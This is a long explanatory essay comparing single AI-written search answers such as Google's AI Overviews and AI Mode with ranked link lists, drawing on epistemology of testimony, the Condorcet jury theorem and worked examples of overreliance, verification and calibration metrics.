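# Single AI answers, ranked sources and the reader's independent judgment

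## From a ranked list of links to one written answer

A search engine finds web pages that match a user's words. For about twenty-five years, the leading engines returned a list of links with the best match first, and the user chose what to read. Since 2023, the large search companies have also used language models to write a few paragraphs in reply on the spot. A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce plausible sentences. On Google, the most widely used search engine, this text now often appears above the links.

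Readers given ten links have to decide which publisher to open and believe, but they can skip that step when they get a single written answer. Researchers therefore want to know whether people still check what they read, whether their confidence matches their accuracy, and whether large numbers of people who read the same answers end up with the same beliefs. Designers want to find the links, warnings and training methods that leave readers able to judge for themselves.

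An *answer engine* is a search tool that replies with one answer written by a language model, with or without links. *Ranked results* are the older format, a list of links with titles and short extracts that the search engine puts in order. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) call the move from ranked results to answer engines a shift from navigation to synthesis.

### How each design handles a question

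Suppose someone types "how often do adults need vaccines".

A ranked engine does most of its work before the query arrives. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and copy what they find. The engine uses these copies to build an index, like the one at the back of a book, that records which pages each word appears on. When the vaccine query comes in, the engine looks up the matching pages and scores each one. The score combines many signals, including how closely the words match, how many other sites link to the page, how prominent those sites are, how recent the page is and where the user lives. Google does not publish the full formula. The engine lists the highest-scoring pages, each with a title, an address and a snippet, which is a line or two of text from the page.

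For this query, the list might include pages from a national health agency, a hospital and a pharmacy chain, along with a newspaper article about a change to the official schedule. The user sees these sources together before opening any of them, and may well consider that the pharmacy sells vaccinations. The user then opens one or two pages and combines the information on flu, tetanus and shingles without help.

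An answer engine also relies on an index, but a language model turns the results into a written answer. The engine first rewrites the query, often splitting it into narrower searches such as "tetanus booster interval adults" and "shingles vaccine age", and retrieves passages for each. Many systems match by meaning as well as by wording. They convert the query and every passage into long lists of numbers and keep the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. The engine puts these passages in the model's prompt, along with standing instructions from the company, and the model writes an answer from the passages. Finally, the engine attaches links, either to single sentences or at the end. The core of this procedure, fetching documents first and then having the model write from them, is usually called *retrieval-augmented generation* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language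 Models as Search Engines*). Without retrieval, the model can draw only on what it learned in training.

Google's main product of this kind is the *AI Overview*, a written summary on the results page, usually above the links. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a custom version of Google's Gemini model writes the summary, working alongside the ordinary ranking system and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. Google intends readers to be able to trace every claim to a page the system retrieved.

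Those pages are often not the ones at the top of the ranked list. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries from a US location in March and April 2026. In the AI Overviews, 29.8% of the cited web domains did not appear anywhere on the first page of results for the same query. So a reader who scrolls down from the answer to the list may see different evidence from that behind the answer. The links inside the answer lead to its evidence more directly.

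Google also decides when to show an AI Overview. It says it does so when the overview would add something to the ordinary results and the company has high confidence in the quality, and that it holds back on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-moving topics. It does not publish the thresholds. The clearest pattern visible from outside is that questions bring up more AI Overviews than other queries do. Xu and colleagues got one for 64.7% of queries in question form and for 9.5% of the others. Those are averages over all topics, but they suggest that "how often do adults need vaccines" is much more likely to bring up a written answer than "adult vaccine schedule". Xu and colleagues add that less experienced searchers may therefore see more AI answers, since practised searchers tend to type keywords.

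### What drops out of view, and what the reader gains

Advice on tetanus boosters shows the difference. American health authorities have long recommended a booster every ten years, while British authorities regard five doses as enough for most people's lifetime. A ranked page can show both recommendations in its snippets, and an attentive user will notice that they differ. An answer engine may give both positions, as a good answer would, but it may also pick one or blend them into a phrase such as "boosters are usually recommended every ten years". Someone who reads only that phrase can't tell that two competent bodies gave different advice about the same vaccine.

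The publishers' names also become less prominent. A ranked list shows them side by side before the reader sees any claim. Most written answers include links, but the reader sees the names one at a time, after each claim. Sentences from the health agency and the pharmacy chain appear in the same tone in the answer.

Omissions are even harder to notice. A reader can check a sentence against the page it links to, but a sentence the model left out, perhaps one about pregnancy or a weakened immune system, has no link to check. Ranked results also omit a great deal, but a list with more entries below and further pages after it at least looks like a selection, while a well-made paragraph looks complete.

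But a single written answer also has real advantages. How often adults need vaccines depends on the vaccine, the person's age and their health, and each web page tends to cover only part of this. Combining the parts is tedious, and a language model does it in seconds. An answer engine can also respond to a question that no page addresses directly, such as what a 67-year-old who had a tetanus shot in 2015 should arrange before a trip to Brazil. People do use answer engines this way. Queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, are about three times as long as traditional ones, according to Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, a report on the October 2026 earnings call of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

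Ranked lists also steer people, so they are not a neutral baseline for judging answer engines. Most people open something near the top, and an industry exists to push clients' pages higher. Someone who searches for reasons to avoid a vaccine will find pages that supply them. A user who reads three snippets and opens nothing has hardly consulted a source. According to Xu and colleagues, Google always selected what to show, but users selected what to read and whom to trust. An answer engine does much of the users' selecting for them.

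### From snippets to AI Mode

Google was putting answers on its results page long before language models could write them. Instant answers gave the weather, a currency conversion or a celebrity's age. From 2014, Google also showed featured snippets, each a passage from one web page placed above the list of links. The vaccine question might bring up two sentences from a health agency. Readers already saw one answer first, but it was quoted from a named publisher, and a reader who distrusted the publisher could discount it.

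ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, wrote fluent answers from its training alone. In February 2023 Microsoft added a similar chatbot to its Bing search engine. Google began testing written answers in its own search that May and launched them publicly as AI Overviews in 2024. Aral and colleagues recall famous mistakes from the launch, such as advice to eat rocks for nutrients and to glue cheese onto pizza, but these did not slow the rollout. By their count, AI Overviews reached 7 countries in 2024 and 229 countries and territories in 2025. Competitors also introduced written answers, through OpenAI's ChatGPT Search, Copilot in Bing, similar products from Anthropic and Perplexity, and AI-assisted answers in the smaller search engines DuckDuckGo and Brave.

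AI Mode goes further than AI Overviews, which appear at the top of a results page. It replaces the page with a conversation in which each follow-up question builds on the last. Google first offered it as an experiment to paying subscribers in March 2025, opened it to all US users on 20 May 2025 and expanded it to more than 40 other countries that October, according to PPC Land's *Google Search gets agents, a new search box and Gemini 3.5* (2026).

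Then, on 19 May 2026, Google announced a redesign of the search box. Liz Reid, its head of Search, called this the biggest upgrade to the box in more than 25 years. Google wanted the box to handle the longer, more complicated queries that people had learned to put to chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Google Revamps Search for AI Era, Debuts Coding Tools* (2026). The new box grows as the user types, accepts images and documents, and has a shortcut to AI Mode beneath it, according to 9to5Google's *Google gets ‘intelligent’ Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more* (2026). VentureBeat's *Google just redesigned the search box* reported that Google also merged AI Overviews and AI Mode into one flow, a less visible change that matters more here. Users no longer had to choose between an ordinary results page and an AI conversation. A follow-up question under an AI Overview now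 leads straight into AI Mode.

Google did not make AI Mode the default. PPC Land's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) quotes the search analyst Marie Haynes, who thought it was getting close and said that in her own use she had not needed to click on any of the websites.

### The results page in late 2026

Since the redesign, the written answer has taken up more of the screen. Until the summer, an AI Overview normally opened as a short extract, and the user had to press "Show more" to read the rest. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses*, reported in late August that for some queries the full answer loaded at once, with a box for follow-up questions already open and the ordinary links far below. A few days later Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, asked the desktop version to define several terms and got a fully expanded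 answer each time, which often filled the browser window. The same searches still gave the shortened form on a phone.

Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default* that by 11 November Google was expanding AI Overviews for definitions by default, and users had to scroll to reach any web result. Robby Stein of Google had told him in August that answers expand only on topics where Google's systems determine it is most useful, and that the expansion stops if the user has begun to scroll. The vaccine question needs more than a definition, so Google may still show a shortened summary first.

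Links have become more prominent over the same months, but within the answer. In October, Budaraju (2026) announced for Google, in *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, clearer links and more context about sources. *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026) lists the changes: more links within the text and higher up in it, thumbnails on the links at the end of an answer, and a trial of a separate section for official websites at the top of AI Mode responses. For the vaccine question, that section could put a health agency's own page above the written answer. The other new links mostly support a text the user is already reading, whereas the old list let users choose what to read.

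Google says people want both AI answers and web pages. In an interview transcribed in November by Schwartz (2026) in *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*, Reid said that a web page that only gives the time zone in Japan is no longer much use, while demand holds up for personal experience, opinion and in-depth research. Her distinction is sensible, but it doesn't neatly cover vaccine intervals, which look like simple facts even though they rest on expert judgment that differs between countries.

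Google reported that AI Overviews had over 2 billion monthly users in July 2025 and more than 2.5 billion in June 2026 (EconoTimes, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, 2026). AI Mode had 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*, and more than 1 billion monthly users by July 2026, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Daily and monthly counts are not directly comparable, so the growth is smaller than it looks. Chatbots have not drawn this audience away. Southern (2026), in *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*, reports a finding by the analytics firm Similarweb that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. Most people who see AI answers in search did not seek them out, and Xu and colleagues warn that many may not realise that a machine wrote the text.

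A monthly count includes people who saw only one AI Overview in June, so it doesn't measure how often the answers appear. Estimates of that vary widely with the queries used. Xu and colleagues got an AI Overview for 13.7% of their trending queries, while Aral and colleagues got one for 67% of the US queries in their fixed set in 2025. The share of questions in each set helps explain the gap. Only about one in thirteen of the trending searches was a question, judging by the rates that Xu and colleagues give for questions and for other queries, while Aral and colleagues drew partly on a collection of natural-language questions. Neither figure is a share of all Google searches, and both predate the May redesign.

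Pichai also said that Google's AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week. That total can rise with the number of searches even if people click less often per search, as they do when an AI Overview appears.

### Four terms for trust in a machine's answer

Answers at this scale will sometimes be wrong. Sadeddine and colleagues name three causes of error that persist as models improve: invented facts, poor reasoning, and misconceptions reproduced from human-written training text. The effect of these errors depends largely on what readers do with the answers, and research on automated aids has terms for this behavior.

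*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong answer. For example, a 70-year-old woman might read in an AI Overview that a flu vaccination lasts five years, believe it, and skip her next four annual shots.

*Underreliance* means rejecting a correct answer. For example, someone reads that people need a flu vaccine every year, dismisses this because a machine wrote it, and still thinks one dose is enough.

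A designer has to watch both how many wrong answers readers accept and how many right ones they reject, because it is easy to reduce one by raising the other. If ninety of a hundred answers are right, a reader who accepts them all picks up ten false beliefs. A blunt warning that leads the same reader to reject half the answers at random would cut the false beliefs to about five, but the reader would also miss about forty-five true ones. The reader is better off only with a way to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

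*Automation bias* is the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search for evidence. A nurse who used to look up the official schedule before advising a patient now reads the AI Overview instead. This differs from overreliance because she shows the bias even when the answer is correct, although the habit does no visible harm until the answer is wrong.

*Calibration* is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who feels 90% sure of each of ten facts about vaccines, but is right about six, is badly calibrated. They would be well calibrated if they felt 60% sure of each.

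## What independent judgment means and why it matters

Most of what anyone believes about vaccines comes from other people. Even an immunologist who has run trials of one vaccine relies on colleagues for results on the others. Philosophers call what people learn from others' speech or writing *testimony*, and nobody could manage without it. So a reader who trusts a written answer hasn't necessarily given up independent judgment. A useful definition of independent judgment has to identify what readers need to keep while trusting their sources most of the time.

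### When trust is rational

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that people can have good reason to believe something without having evidence for it themselves. Suppose a doctor has studied the trials of a tetanus vaccine and her patient has not. If the patient has good reason to think she did the necessary work, he has good reason to believe her. Hardwig admitted that this is an odd kind of reason, because it bears on whether the doctor knows what she is talking about and adds nothing to the case for the vaccine. A chain of such trust therefore has to end with someone who has evidence for the claim itself.

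Hardwig went further and argued that a rational layperson will often decline to make up his own mind. He thought Kant's advice to think for oneself was a romantic ideal, because someone who followed it on every subject would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than the experts could have given him. Vetting the experts doesn't make a layperson self-sufficient, since a patient who asks other doctors about a cardiologist is relying on those doctors. Experts also rely on one another. Hardwig cites a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom could not have explained how the team arrived at a given number in it.

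He did allow exceptions. A layperson may reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument. If the experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief where possible.

An answer engine adds a step that the reader has to trust. A reader who takes the ten-year tetanus interval from an AI Overview is trusting both the health agency that weighed the studies and the model that summarised the agency's page. Hardwig's argument supports trusting the agency, because it did the inquiry, but supports trusting the summary only if the reader has some reason to think the summary is faithful.

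Linda Zagzebski goes further in defending authority. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on a question, though most people would only add it to them. She calls this preemption and considers it justified when the person conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than working the matter out alone. She adapted both preemption and this condition from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, and she counts even a GPS system as an authority.

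An example shows the appeal of preemption. Suppose an adviser is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a reader is right on 60%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 questions in a hundred, and the adviser will be right on 36 of those. A reader who always follows the adviser gets 90 right, while one who keeps his own answer in a random half of the disagreements gets 75 right.

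Critics have raised several objections to the idea. Arnon Keren pointed out that a person who disagrees with an expert can also suspend judgment, which is sometimes better than following the expert. Zagzebski replied that the expert can suspend judgment too, and that the follower should then do the same. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that replacing all of one's earlier reasons has problematic results. An obvious worry of this kind for readers of AI answers is that someone who has set aside everything they knew about a subject has little left to help them notice a mistake.

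Zagzebski holds that deferring to a source is compatible with autonomy because the judgment that the source deserves trust is the person's own. The person still has to make that judgment, and needs evidence to do so. A driver whose GPS sends them to a dead end trusts it less next time, but a woman who reads that a flu vaccination lasts five years may never learn that this is false, even if she catches flu in the third winter.

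### Many believers, one source

People often judge a claim by how many others accept it. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) explained when this works and when it fails. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A newcomer might hear the same claim from the guru and a thousand followers, but only the guru's opinion is evidence.

Goldman demonstrated this with probabilities. The strength of a piece of evidence for a hypothesis H is the probability of seeing that evidence if H is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if H is false. Let X and Y stand for two people's each believing H. Then the strength of their agreement is

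$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the second believer's contribution. A blind follower agrees with X whether H is true or false, so the fraction is 1 divided by 1, and multiplying by it changes nothing. The fraction is also 1 for someone who copies X only 80% of the time, provided the rate is the same for truths and falsehoods. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

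Suppose an answer engine is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and someone with no prior view reads its answer. That person should be 90% confident in it. A friend who repeats the answer without thinking should not change that confidence. If the friend would accept 95% of the engine's right answers but only 60% of its wrong ones, the friend's agreement should raise it to about 93%. If the friend never saw the engine's answer and got the same one from a separate source, equally reliable and with unrelated errors, confidence should rise to about 99%.

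A second believer adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person can reach the belief without relying on the first, like another eyewitness or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. Or they can listen to the first person's reasons, look for objections and find that the objections fail. The second way matters for design because it means people can read an AI answer first and still judge it independently.

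Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A possible counterexample is a guru whose followers chose him carefully for his record. The size of his following would then be some evidence of that record, even if his followers now copy him blindly. This gives little reason to treat agreement among AI Overview readers as evidence, since most of them did not choose the source, which Google put on a page they were already using.

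### A working definition

*Epistemic independence* is the ability and disposition to assess a claim on grounds other than the say-so of the system that supplied it. An independent user of an answer engine can tell when to defer and how to test a claim, and could find out if the source were wrong.

Readers need evidence about a source to judge when to defer to it. Goldman gives the example of a man in a parked car with his eyes closed, listening to a stranger describe the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the stranger until he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. For choosing between experts, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their past record. Publishers' names supply a little of this evidence, which is one reason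 it matters that written answers make those names less prominent. Goldman also warns that a quick, smooth performance is an unreliable sign of expertise. This warning applies especially to language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right.

Testing a claim rarely requires expert knowledge. Goldman distinguishes *esoteric* statements, which only specialists can assess, from *exoteric* ones, which outsiders can assess too. Most readers cannot judge a tetanus vaccine trial, but they can open the cited page and check whether it gives the ten-year figure, whether it is about adults, and which country's agency published it and when. They can also look for a second source that did not copy the first.

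Designers and publishers have some control over how independent their readers can be. Even a careful reader has little chance of finding out that the source is wrong if every page within reach repeats the same mistake, or if the answer omits the fact that British and American authorities disagree.

Under this definition, a reader can be independent without checking every answer. A reader who has found a health agency reliable and accepts its vaccine schedule without further research is still independent, as long as she would notice a serious warning sign. Distrust doesn't make a reader independent either. Someone who rejects half of all AI answers at random is as much a non-discriminating reflector as someone who accepts them all, because neither person's response depends on whether the answer is true.

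### What a group loses when everyone reads the same answer

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a result about majority votes now known as the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. On average about 60 of the 101 votes are correct, and the wrong votes seldom reach the 51 needed to win. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100%.

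If all 101 people instead accept one answer from a source that is right 90% of the time, the majority is also right 90% of the time. Each member is more reliable than before, but the group is less reliable. When people judge independently, about 40 of them are wrong on each question. Sharing one answer lowers the average to about 10, but on any one question either nobody is wrong or all 101 are.

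Whether each person's accuracy or the majority's matters more depends on the decision. People deciding when to get their own tetanus boosters each benefit from the more accurate answer, while a committee setting a national vaccine schedule, or an electorate in a referendum, acts on the majority's view. Errors are also easier to correct when they differ from person to person, because someone who is wrong will soon meet someone who disagrees.

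When the shared answer is wrong, the majority avoids the error only if more than half the group catches it. If each reader independently has a 40% chance of catching it, the majority avoids the error about 2% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the majority avoids it about 98% of the time. As long as few readers reject correct answers, a group at the higher rate would be right on nearly every question, which is better than it could do with the answer alone or with no answer. Real readers do miss such errors. In the health experiment in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), for example, people gave fewer correct answers when the AI Overview was wrong.

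The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The question must have two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter must vote honestly and be more likely right than wrong. Most importantly, one voter's error must not make another's more likely. The result also depends on how accurate each voter is. If each of the 101 voters is right only 55% of the time, the independent majority is right about 84% of the time, which is less often than the shared answer. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

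Ranked results never met the independence assumption either. Thousands of people who open the same top link share its mistakes, so the 98% figure is an ideal and doesn't describe how groups performed before answer engines. The theorem cannot settle the empirical question of whether AI answers have made people's beliefs more alike than ranked results did.

Groups also need variety while they are still gathering evidence. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who choose between a familiar treatment and a new one that may be slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever treatment currently looks better, sees how it turns out, and shares the results with certain colleagues. When everyone shares with everyone, a few unlucky early results can lead the whole community to drop the new treatment, and nobody then collects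 the data that would have revealed the mistake. When each scientist hears from only a few others, the bad news spreads more slowly, and somebody is more likely to keep testing the new treatment long enough to learn that it works. In the simulations, communities with fewer connections reached the truth more often, though they took longer.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) narrowed this finding. The benefit appears mainly when the problem is hard, for example because the community is small, each scientist collects little data, or the two treatments are nearly equal. Unlike Zollman's scientists, most search users generate no data. The closest parallel is among people who do, such as researchers and doctors. If they all read the same summary saying that an idea has failed, fewer of them may go on to test it.

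### The dispute over single answers in search

Computer scientists were arguing about single answers before ChatGPT existed. In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and two colleagues at Google (2021) argued for replacing ranked lists. They said that people with a question would rather ask an expert, and that sorting through the possible answers a search engine gives them is a significant mental burden. They proposed a single model that would absorb the contents of the web, replace the index and ranking, and write answers as good as a human expert's.

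Metzler and colleagues gave the example of a query about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returned relevant documents with snippets, while a language model of the time returned a coherent paragraph with no sign of where it came from or how complete it was. They wanted a system that would lay out the evidence on both sides and cite its sources. They set five standards for such an answer: it should draw on authoritative sources, show where its information comes from, avoid bias, cover a range of perspectives, and use language the reader understands. They described language models without links to sources as dilettantes. Today's answer engines look much like this proposal, except that they have kept the index Metzler and colleagues hoped to remove.

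Potthast, Hagen and Stein, in *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021), were more worried. They described how search engines went from listing sources to recommending one source, and then to extracting an answer from it, and argued that this has greater drawbacks for both users and developers than they might expect. In a seminar report by Anand, Cavedon and colleagues (2020), Potthast had said that users gain speed and convenience, but in return they risk errors and consider fewer possible explanations. Participants in *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of 22 people, said they knowingly accepted a risk of misinformation in return for less effort.

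The most direct reply to the Google researchers came from Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*. They argued that language models only produce plausible strings of words and cannot reason, an objection that has lost most of its force as models have improved. They also argued that people search to explore a subject, compare options and work out what to ask, as well as to get answers, and that a single answer can cut that process short. This second argument doesn't depend on how good the models are.

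One of their examples is a tenant who asks who can help her avoid eviction. The matching pages come from government offices, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. If an answer engine blends a few of these into a paragraph, the tenant doesn't see the range of organisations or learn to tell them apart. In another example, an American looks for the phone number of a 24-hour advice nurse without knowing that the right number depends on his insurer. He might realise that the choice matters if he saw the names of different health providers on a ranked page, but not if he were given a single number.

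Shah and Bender also thought that a direct answer sounds too final and can endorse a bad question. In 2021, for example, Google answered a query about the ugliest language in India with Kannada, which some 40 million people speak. They thought presenting two sides doesn't fully solve the problem, because readers also need to know how much support each side has and from whom.

A better-designed answer engine could deal with some of these cases by asking the caller which insurer he has, or by listing the tenant's options with a note on who runs each organisation. Metzler and colleagues asked for sources and a range of perspectives from the start. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether companies will build answers that show this range, and whether readers learn as much from a summary of the options as from sorting through the options themselves.

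Defenders of single answers can also point out that people who use a ranked list defer to an algorithm too. *Addressing People's Information Needs* notes that a result's position strongly biases what people click. Someone who opens the top result and believes it has let the search engine choose which source to trust. That source may be wrong or unhelpful. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) found that 10–15% of responses in search results were incorrect, and many other pages gave no clear answer. Shah and Bender accept that ranked search has serious faults, including placing misinformation beside credible sources and repeating racist stereotypes. They also grant that a conversational system can suit a simple lookup.

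Synthesis also helps people whom ranked lists serve badly. *Delphic Costs and Benefits in Web Search* (2023) counts time, mental effort and a mismatch with the user's language or reading level among the costs of searching. A parent with ten minutes to spare or a recent immigrant who struggles to read English may get nothing useful from ten links about vaccine schedules. A summary in plain words, translated if necessary, could give either of them a correct belief they would otherwise lack. But these readers are among the least able to check the summary against its sources, so they depend most on the engine being right.

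## How to measure checking, confidence and variety of belief

An experiment can show whether a parent with ten minutes learns more about vaccines from a written summary or from ten links. The researcher randomly assigns people to an answer engine, ranked results or no search tool, and gives everyone the same questions. People answer and rate their confidence both before and after they search. The researcher deliberately makes some of the AI answers wrong. The ranked list must include a matching false claim near the top, because ranked results mislead people too and an error-free list would have an unfair advantage. Software records which pages people open.

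### Reliance on right and wrong answers

Agreeing with an answer engine is good when the engine is right and bad when it is wrong, so the researcher counts the two cases separately:

$$\text{overreliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{wrong answers shown}} \qquad \text{underreliance rate} = \frac{\text{right answers rejected}}{\text{right answers shown}}$$

Suppose four readers each see an engine's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. The engine is right on 80 and wrong on 20. A reader who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one, since there are only two options.

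| Reader | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Agreement with the engine | Final accuracy | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Ben | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68% | 80% | 20% |
| Carla | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Dev | 60 | 0 | 60% | 80% | 0% | 25% |

Ben and Carla agree with the engine equally often, but Carla catches every error and Ben catches four. Ana and Dev are equally accurate, although Ana believes every answer, while Dev catches all the errors but also rejects a quarter of the right answers. Ben accepts 80% of both right and wrong answers, which makes him a non-discriminating reflector in Goldman's sense.

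A simple measure of how well a reader tells right answers from wrong ones is the share of right answers accepted minus the overreliance rate. Ana and Ben score 0 points, Dev 75 and Carla 100. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws a similar, formal distinction between how often people follow advice and how well they distinguish one case from another.

Ratings of trust are even less informative than agreement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and noted that people can trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six questions with chatbot answers, three of them deliberately wrong. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Across all six questions,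 the two effects cancelled out and trust appeared to make no difference.

A reader may also agree with an answer because they already believed it. This is why many researchers ask for a first answer before showing the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures that count only cases where the first answer and the AI's differ:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switched from wrong to right}}{\text{first answer wrong, AI right}} \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{kept the right answer}}{\text{first answer right, AI wrong}}$$

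Suppose Ben got 60 of the 100 questions right before he saw the engine's answers. The engine got 80 questions right. Ben had already answered 48 of those correctly, and he switched to the engine's answer on 16 of the other 32, so his relative AI reliance is 50%. On the 20 questions that the engine got wrong, Ben started with 12 correct answers and kept 4 of them, so his relative self-reliance is 33%. His final answers matched the engine's on 80 questions, but on 56 of those he had given the same answer before seeing the engine's.

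Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this two-step design. It suits a doctor who already has a diagnosis in mind better than it suits someone doing a search. People who look up the interval between tetanus shots often have no answer to start with, and committing to one may make them read more critically or defend their guess. A one-step design is closer to ordinary searching and still gives the overreliance and underreliance rates, but it can't show who changed their mind. Researchers can use both designs, with a separate group for each.

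Published rates of overreliance are not always comparable because researchers classify the same case differently. When a reader starts out wrong, sees a wrong AI answer and stays wrong, one convention in Raees and Papangelis' review counts this as overreliance, while another excludes the case because the AI changed nothing.

Long answers are also harder to score, because a reader can believe some statements and doubt others. An AI Overview on adult vaccines, for example, might make eight statements, one of them false. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a single accept-or-reject score doesn't fit such cases. They suggest measuring how much of the answer people adopt, down to single sentences, and what happens later. For the vaccine answer, a researcher could ask about each of the eight statements separately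 and check a month later whether the person booked the right booster.

### Checking

Verification means consulting evidence beyond the answer to test it. Clicks are the easiest sign of verification to record, but researchers often misread them. People may open a cited page to test a claim, read more about the subject or book an appointment, and they may also verify a claim without opening any citations. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a browser extension recorded the pages people visited, and only about 1% of visits to non-AI pages were to pages the chatbot had linked to. Counting clicks on citations would have missed nearly all of this searching. People who visited more non-AI pages were no more accurate, so the visits were not proof of successful verification either.

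A better record shows whether the person opened a page that bears on the claim, whether they stayed long enough to reach the relevant passage, and whether they changed their answer when the page contradicted it. The researcher can then split the overreliance rate into two parts. Let $c$ be the share of wrong answers that people check, $a_0$ the share they accept without checking, among those they don't check, and $a_1$ the share they still accept after checking:

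$$\text{overreliance rate} = (1-c)\,a_0 + c\,a_1$$

If people check 30% of wrong answers, accept 90% of the unchecked ones and still accept 40% of the checked ones, the overreliance rate is 75%. Doubling the amount of checking would lower it to 60%. Making every check succeed, without any extra checking, would lower it to 63%. So a design that gets people to open more pages and one that makes the evidence easier to find on the page can do about equally well. The 60% figure assumes that people who have to be prompted to check are as good at it as those who already do, which may be optimistic.

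### Confidence

To measure calibration, the researcher asks after each question how likely the person thinks it is, from 0 to 100%, that their answer is right. The simplest summary is

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a positive result means that people are too sure and a negative one that they are not sure enough. But errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a reader answers 100 questions. She is 90% confident on 50 of them and 50% confident on the other 50, and she gets 35 right in each set. Her mean confidence and her accuracy are both 70%, so her overconfidence is zero, although she was too sure on the first set and not sure enough on the second.

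Expected calibration error avoids this. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used it to study people's confidence in AI answers. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each bin:

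$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $n_m$ the number in bin $m$. The reader above is 20 points off in both bins, so her calibration error is 20 points. Because calibration error doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, researchers should report it alongside overconfidence.

Neither figure measures whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a woman who gets 60% of general-knowledge questions right. She gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. She is overconfident by 26 points, and with each confidence level in its own bin, her calibration error is 38 points. Yet she could avoid every mistake by looking up every answer she rated 80%. The usual measure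 of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Her AUC is 1, the maximum. The reader who was right on 35 out of 50 at both confidence levels has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Some researchers use the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The woman in Fleming and Lau's example scores 0.262. Someone equally accurate who says 60% every time scores slightly better, at 0.24, even though their confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so reporting the two separately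 is safer.

Measured overconfidence also depends on the choice of questions. A person who is always 80% confident in an engine's answers is 30 points overconfident if the engine is right half the time, and 10 points underconfident if it is right 90% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' own confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50 to 63% of them right. That suits a study of whether people notice weak answers, but it makes people look more overconfident than easier questions would. A comparison of two interfaces therefore needs the same questions and the same error rate for both.

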